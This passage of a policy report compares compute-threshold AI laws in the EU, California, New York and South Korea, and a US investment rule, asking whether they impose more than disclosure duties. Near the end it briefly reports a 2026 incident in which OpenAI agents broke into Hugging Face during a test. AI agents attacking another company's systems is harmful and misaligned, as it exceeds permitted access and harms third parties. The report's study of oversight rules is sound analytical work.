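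Newer models do not always use more compute. Epoch thought that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less than the earlier GPT-4.5. A company's latest model can therefore be further from a threshold than its predecessor, even if it is more capable.

These estimates date from 2025, and the leading companies have released several generations of models since. Only the developers could supply reliable totals for the closed models of 2026, and the laws give the public no right to see those totals. EU regulators may therefore know far better than anyone outside the companies how many models exceed 10^25, while California officials have no equivalent source for 10^26.

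### Three developers compared

The table below applies the laws to three invented companies. Each has trained one general-purpose language model and offers it everywhere these laws apply. The headings give training compute and annual revenue. The New York duties start on 1 January 2027.

| Law | 4 × 10^25, any revenue | 2 × 10^26, $40 million | 2 × 10^26, $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model; also document it, publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy | Same | Same |
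| California SB 53 | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | Also publish and follow a framework, send the state summaries of internal-use risk and run an anonymous reporting channel |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | Also publish and follow a framework, register with the state and send it summaries of internal-use risk |
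| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None under Article 32 | If the system meets the two other conditions: manage risks, respond to incidents and file the results | Same, and appoint a representative if it has no office in Korea |
| U.S. outbound investment rule | None | None | None |

The company with $40 million in revenue has used five times as much compute as the one in the first column, but its duties in California are lighter than the first company's in the EU. The EU's fixed maximum fine of 15 million euros is more than a third of the small company's annual revenue, while SB 53 sets no state penalty for a developer of its size. A California Legislature (2025) analysis describes SB 53 as requiring reports from large developers, so a small developer that relied on that summary could miss its own duties.

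The first company could become a frontier developer in California without starting a new model. If it used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning after release, the model's total would reach 1.1 × 10^26. The company would then have to publish a report when it released the substantially modified version.

None of the three companies has duties under the outbound investment rule, which applies to investors. If they were private Chinese companies, the rule would ban covered American investment in all of them, because each has used more than 10^25 operations. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent annual audit of the company with $2 billion in revenue.

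### Compute as a proxy for risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made one of the best-known objections to compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* summarises her view that training compute has no stable relationship with risk, and that thresholds don't account for how much of a model's capability comes from the way people use it after training.

Better algorithms weaken the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce would take a tenth as many after two and a half years. A law with a fixed threshold would cover the first model with the ability but miss later ones trained with less compute, which might come from less careful developers.

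Computation at the time of use is harder for a threshold to capture. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or make many attempts and select the best, without further training. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that does more work at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, and a hundredfold reduction may be unusual. But even a tenfold reduction would bring training compute from California's threshold down to the EU's.

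*Beyond Training* also cites four ways to stay below a threshold, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute after training. The EU's rules partly address this by requiring a provider that merges existing models to count the compute used to train them. California counts a developer's own fine-tuning. No counting rule covers the last method, because the extra compute isn't used for training.

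Researchers also disagree about how predictably compute produces dangerous abilities. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, but abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations could barely do arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at around that level. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. That may explain the shape of the curve, but regulators often care whether the model succeeds, because almost breaking into a network does much less harm than getting in.

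Defenders of thresholds accept much of this, so Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* agrees and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. It also argues that courts could use training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm, even where no statute sets a threshold.

A compute threshold handles models it wrongly includes much better than models it wrongly leaves out. When an EU provider contests the classification of a weak model, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider cannot win by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model safe, and its duties continue while the Commission reviews the case. The provider of a harmless model therefore does some unnecessary work, but the requirement to examine a model never applies to a dangerous one that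 stays below the threshold.

Hooker's objection is therefore most serious for the laws in California, New York and South Korea. These laws set the higher threshold, and officials there, unlike the Commission, cannot designate a model below it.

Regulating use directly would have its own problems. *Beyond Training* examined 20 methods, such as monitoring and restricting what models do in operation, and found that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself, and checking individual requests raises privacy concerns that checking a training run does not. The paper still considers training compute useful as a first screen. It disagrees with the defenders mainly about how much else a government needs.

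### How the numbers can change

A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models should rise as developers spend more on training, but one meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, because a smaller training run will be enough to reach that level.

The EU's law takes the first approach. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the member states' governments can block by objecting.

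*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, and a review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April 2026, Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Digital Omnibus took effect in July.

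Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for the first company in the table, whose model was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The model would stay in the category only if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models or the Commission designated it. But in February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on designation. A higher threshold would make designation more important, so it would be sensible to improve the designation criteria first.

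The Commission can change its counting rules more easily than the threshold, because the rules are in guidelines that it can amend or withdraw. Such a change could matter as much as a new threshold. For example, if the Commission began to count the training of larger models used for distillation, some small models would pass 10^25. However, the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what counts under the Act.

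In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, so the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, due from 1 January 2027, have no effect unless legislators pass a bill. The department could also recommend a clearer counting rule that would settle whether the developer in the earlier example is covered. New York has no equivalent annual review, and its regulator probably cannot change the statutory threshold by rule, so the legislature would have to act there too.

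South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by amending the presidential decree, and could change how developers count compute through the ministerial notice. This makes the Korean threshold easier to update than California's, but also easier to raise under pressure from industry.

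## Did compute triggers survive only as transparency and notification duties?

Transparency and notification duties are only part of what remains. The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, but the EU and South Korea also require them to reduce risks, and the U.S. outbound investment rule bans some deals. "Survived" is also misleading, because legislators dropped most of the stronger duties before they became law.

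### The claim

The clearest statement of the claim is in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It finds that U.S. state bills are "converging toward narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations". Bills with heavier duties, such as California's SB 1047, failed. After California passed the less controversial SB 53, New York's act and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards the same model.

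Other publications also describe the laws in terms of transparency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the state acts "transparency-centered legislation". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the EU, South Korean and Californian laws under a heading about transparency requirements.

CSIS's finding is about American states. CSIS does not claim that governments use training compute in all five instruments only to decide who must publish and report, and never to decide how safe a model must be. The four measures it lists as common to the rules it compared include assessing and reducing risks, which a company cannot do just by publishing a document.

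### The duties in one table

The table sorts the duties of the five instruments into the five kinds defined at the start. New York has two rows, one for the text signed in December 2025 and one for the amended text that will apply from 2027. "Large" marks duties that only large frontier developers have. "All" marks EU duties that also apply to general-purpose models below 10^25 operations.

| Instrument | Disclosure | Notification | Process | Self-set commitment | Outcome standard |
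|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Publish a summary of training content (all); inform companies that build on the model (all) | Notify the Commission of the model; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; keep documentation (all); have a copyright policy (all) | None in the Act, but signatories of the Code of Practice set their own risk tiers | None |
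| California SB 53 | Publish a report on each new model; make no misleading statements; publish a framework (large) | Report critical safety incidents; do not punish whistleblowers; send summaries of internal-use risk (large) | Review the framework yearly (large); run an anonymous channel for employees (large) | Follow the framework (large) | None |
| New York, as signed | Publish a redacted safety protocol | Report safety incidents | Test models and record the tests; put safeguards in place | Implement the protocol | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
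| New York, as amended | Publish a report on each new model; publish a framework (large) | Report critical safety incidents; send summaries of internal-use risk (large); register (large) | Review the framework yearly (large) | Follow the framework (large) | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None | File the results of risk management with the ministry | Manage risks throughout the life cycle; monitor and respond to incidents | None | None |
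| U.S. outbound investment rule | None | Report deals with developers above 10^23 operations | Inquire into the target company before investing | None | Do not invest in developers above 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data |

Two California prohibitions fit none of the five kinds of duty. The ban on misleading statements is grouped with disclosure because it protects the accuracy of what developers publish. The ban on retaliation is grouped with notification because it protects employees who warn the authorities.

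The EU's heaviest duties are process duties. Its duties to publish also apply below the threshold, so crossing 10^25 operations adds no new ones under the Act itself. South Korea requires developers to manage risks and report to the ministry on how they do so, but Article 32 does not require them to publish anything. The investment rule requires notice at lower levels of compute and bans the investment at higher ones.

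The claim that compute triggers survived only as transparency and notification duties is most accurate for small frontier developers in California and New York, who have almost no duties except to publish and report. Large frontier developers must also follow their own frameworks.

All five instruments impose notification and process duties. Only three impose a disclosure duty, and only the state laws make a developer's own rules binding. Of the instruments still in force, only the investment rule has an outcome standard. The New York text also had one, but lawmakers replaced that text eight days after it took effect.

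### A developer that admits a danger

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The company publishes this result and then releases the model without any safeguard against requests for such help.

In the EU, the company would have broken its duty to mitigate systemic risks, and its honesty would be no defence. It would also have broken South Korea's duty if the system met the other two conditions. The first New York text would probably have prohibited the release.

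In California, the answer would depend on what the company had promised in its framework. If it had promised to block such requests, it would be breaking its own rules and therefore the law. If it had promised only to consider test results, it might have complied.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk it finds. It adds that a company could in effect write that it does nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant.

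The second objection is probably overstated. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant document". The attorney general could argue that a document without any mitigation is not a framework. However, the California Assembly's legislative analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, without prescribing any standards. A court might therefore reject a framework that contains no mitigation, but would have little basis for rejecting one because its mitigation is weak.

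### The EU's duty to reduce risk

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no maximum level of risk, and under the Code of Practice each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. CSIS describes the Article 55 duties as broadly worded. It reports that companies opposed mandatory outside evaluation while the Code was being drafted, arguing that it went beyond the Act, but that Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators but allows exceptions.

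These are good reasons to deny that Article 55 is a safety standard, but laws often impose a general duty of care and leave an authority or a court to decide later whether someone met it. For example, a driver can break a duty to drive carefully without exceeding the speed limit. The provider's judgement is not final, because the AI Office can test the model and require further measures, and in extreme cases the Commission can take the model off the market.

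Article 55 therefore imposes a substantive obligation, but it sets no limit that a provider can check in advance. Its strictness will depend on what the Commission accepts. No decision restricting or recalling a model under these powers was publicly known by late November 2026, so no precedent shows how much risk is too much.

### South Korea's small fines

A demanding legal duty can still have little effect. Min, a privacy lawyer, calls the Korean system "largely an empty shell" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, citing the grace period, the fines of at most 30 million won and the high compute threshold. Min was writing about the draft decree of September 2025, but the final rules have the same three features.

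Min's criticism is about enforcement. South Korea's law still demands more of developers than California's does, because it requires them to reduce risks, and the ministry can order them to correct a breach. California's maximum penalty is about 50 times as high, but a developer there can be penalised for poor safeguards only if it breaks its own framework.

The duty therefore counts against the claim that compute triggers now impose only transparency and notification duties. It is much weaker evidence that the laws have changed anything in practice, because the ministry says no system yet qualifies as high-performance AI. Min expects real oversight to come from South Korea's privacy law, which has a stronger enforcement agency. That may work for a chatbot that leaks personal data, but privacy law offers little protection against a model that helps someone make a weapon.

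### Rules that a developer can rewrite

The duty to follow one's own framework is the hardest to classify, because a developer can comply by changing the framework. For example, Anthropic publishes its safety rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

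By then, SB 53 had applied for less than two months. If the pledge was part of Anthropic's framework under the act, the attorney general could have sought a penalty if Anthropic broke it before the change. After the change, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days. If the pledge was only in a separate voluntary policy, SB 53 never made it binding, because the act covers only the document a company adopts as its framework.

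The 30-day period could also allow a company to adopt a weaker rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 2 March and publish the new rule on 31 March. The state could argue that the old rule applied until the company published its replacement. That reading fits the purpose of the act better, but the text does not settle the question.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly to prevent this kind of retreat. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly's analysis, it warned that without the law, laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge. It can force a company to publish and explain such a change, which may matter to customers and employees, but it gives the state no power to block the change.

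A company may also act cautiously without a binding promise. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model could find security flaws in software. CSIS considers this consistent with the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but points out that no authority could have compelled it. Another company might have released the same model for commercial reasons.

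The duty to follow a framework is more than a disclosure duty, because a company can break it by what it does, even if everything it publishes is accurate. But the company decides what the duty requires and how long it lasts, and it can amend the framework alone if it announces the change.

### The ban on investment

The investment ban is an outcome standard under the definition used here. Once a Chinese developer has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, a covered deal is illegal regardless of what the investor publishes or assesses. At least one remaining compute trigger therefore does more than require transparency and notification.

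However, the ban doesn't set a safety standard for models. It applies equally to carefully tested and recklessly built models, and the developer may continue training with money from elsewhere. The ban also seems likely to outlast its compute trigger, because the Treasury Department's October 2026 proposal would keep the ban, extend it to many more companies and remove the trigger.

According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not U.S. citizens. As CSIS describes it, the directive named models and did not set a compute threshold. The government has restricted AI for national security reasons, but it has not used training compute to set safety requirements for American developers.

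### What could have survived

The 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 only triggered a duty to report to the government, so the order is not an example of a heavier duty that was later dropped. President Trump revoked the order, which shows that light duties can be repealed too.

SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties on developers in California. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to some fine-tuned versions. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

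- protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to shut down promptly the training run and every copy under its control;
- write and implement a safety protocol that an outsider could check, including its tests and the conditions for a shutdown;
- take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

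The developer would then have had to test the model and add safeguards before releasing it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

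Companies that operated large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' training.

For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also have ordered a developer to stop.

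Legislators softened the bill before passing it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that opponents accused it of requiring developers to guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. The text had required "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from certainty, but the final amendment reduced this to reasonable care. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so its duties never took effect.

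SB 53 also became less strict before it was enacted. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the act covered. They also limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm.

New York is the only case in which legislators enacted a stronger compute-triggered duty on developers and then replaced it with a lighter one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed New York's ban on unreasonable risk first among the differences between the state's bill and SB 53, and labeled it "strict liability". The label fits in one respect, because a developer that carefully followed its own protocol could still have broken the ban. In November 2025, Americans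 for Responsible Innovation praised the New York bill for offering the kind of protection that SB 53 lacked. A month later, the governor signed the bill on condition that lawmakers remove that protection.

The January 2025 export rule on model weights also imposed more than a reporting duty, but the Commerce Department abandoned it before anyone had to comply and did not replace it with a disclosure duty.

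The stronger American duties mostly failed in draft or disappeared before they could have any effect, which supports CSIS's account of what state legislators were willing to accept. That account doesn't describe the EU, where the duty to mitigate systemic risks has been in the AI Act since 2024 and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged.

### The case for disclosure

Governments still know little about how AI companies manage risk. Bommasani and colleagues found in June 2025 that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. They identified gaps in public knowledge about how companies acquire data, protect their models and test them before release, and about the effects of models in use. They recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information legislators need to write better rules later. They also argued that even perfectly designed safety policies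 cannot prevent every harm, so governments need a way to learn about incidents.

California's legislature gave similar reasons in the findings at the start of SB 53. It noted that leading developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Disclosure is also cheap for the state. The Assembly's analysis cites an estimate that Cal OES might need a few million dollars a year to handle the reports.

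Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, praise SB 53 for letting companies fill in its requirements as best practices develop. A technical standard fixed in 2025 could easily have become outdated. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, so their endorsement is not independent of it.

CSIS also argues that a licence or a test before release applies at only one moment, while continuing duties to publish and report can keep up with later changes, since a developer may modify the model and people may find new ways to use it. The 2026 incidents give this argument some support, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, when a rule that applied only at release would not have helped.

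The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to disclosure duties. They argued that leaked summaries of internal risk assessments could help criminals and foreign adversaries, and that a company might face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error. SB 53 partly addresses these objections by keeping the summaries confidential and tying the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation.

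### The case that disclosure falls short

Bommasani and colleagues recommended independent verification as well as disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes their warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which they illustrated with the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the evidence. SB 53 requires disclosure, as they advised, but lost its audit requirement before passage.

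Without verification, the state depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover that a company has broken its rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases, and notes that the act contains no emergency powers to use if a disclosure reveals an immediate danger. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

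The quality of companies' frameworks is another concern. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also cites SaferAI's ratings, in which the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. These assessments cover voluntary practice, so they do not show that SB 53 has failed, but they suggest that a law requiring companies to follow their own policies will enforce some weak ones.

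The Hugging Face attack exposed a failure in incident reporting. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned in October 2025 that SB 53's high bar for reportable incidents might leave governments with too little information to address future harms. Nine months later, Cal OES concluded that an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company did not require a report. The EU defines incidents more broadly, but the Commission still learned of some cases from the press.

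SB 1047 might have done better, assuming OpenAI's model met its compute and cost conditions. Its ban on using dangerous models would probably not have applied, because the bill made an exception for reasonable evaluation. But OpenAI would have needed a shutdown capability and a written protocol before training began. The bill also defined an incident much as the first New York text did, without requiring that anyone be hurt. In this case, SB 1047 would have helped more through its process duties and better reporting than through its power to block a release.

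Nobody can yet measure whether disclosure makes models safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess how the new laws affect risk management or actual harm. California must produce yearly incident reports from 2027, but these will probably not settle the question, because anonymised totals can show how often developers report incidents but not whether a particular company responded well. New York's yearly reports will start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

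### Where the claim holds

Much of the disagreement is about what "substantive" means. It can mean that a law requires more than publishing and reporting, that it sets a minimum level of safety, or that an authority can stop a dangerous release. The table applies each meaning to the rules as they stood in early December 2026, using New York's amended text.

| Instrument | Requires more than publishing and reporting? | Sets a minimum level of safety? | Lets an authority stop a dangerous release? |
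|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | For large developers, mainly by following their own frameworks | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | For large developers, mainly by following their own frameworks | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No | Unclear, but the ministry can order a developer to correct a breach |
| U.S. outbound investment rule | Yes, for investors | No | No, it can only block or undo an investment |

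The claim is wrong about the EU under two of the three meanings. It is also wrong about what South Korea's law requires, although that law has not yet changed any developer's obligations in practice. The investment rule contradicts the claim too, but it does not set safety standards for models. The claim is close to the truth in California and New York, and almost literally true there for developers with $500 million or less in revenue.

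None of the five instruments sets a minimum level of safety, so if that is what "substantive" means, the claim holds for all of them. The EU's requirement of adequate cybersecurity comes closest, but the Act does not define "adequate".

The claim that compute triggers survive only as transparency and notification duties will become less accurate in 2028, when Illinois begins requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. CSIS notes that legislators in California and New York had removed similar requirements from their own bills. The auditor will check whether a company follows its framework, but the company will still decide how much risk that framework allows.
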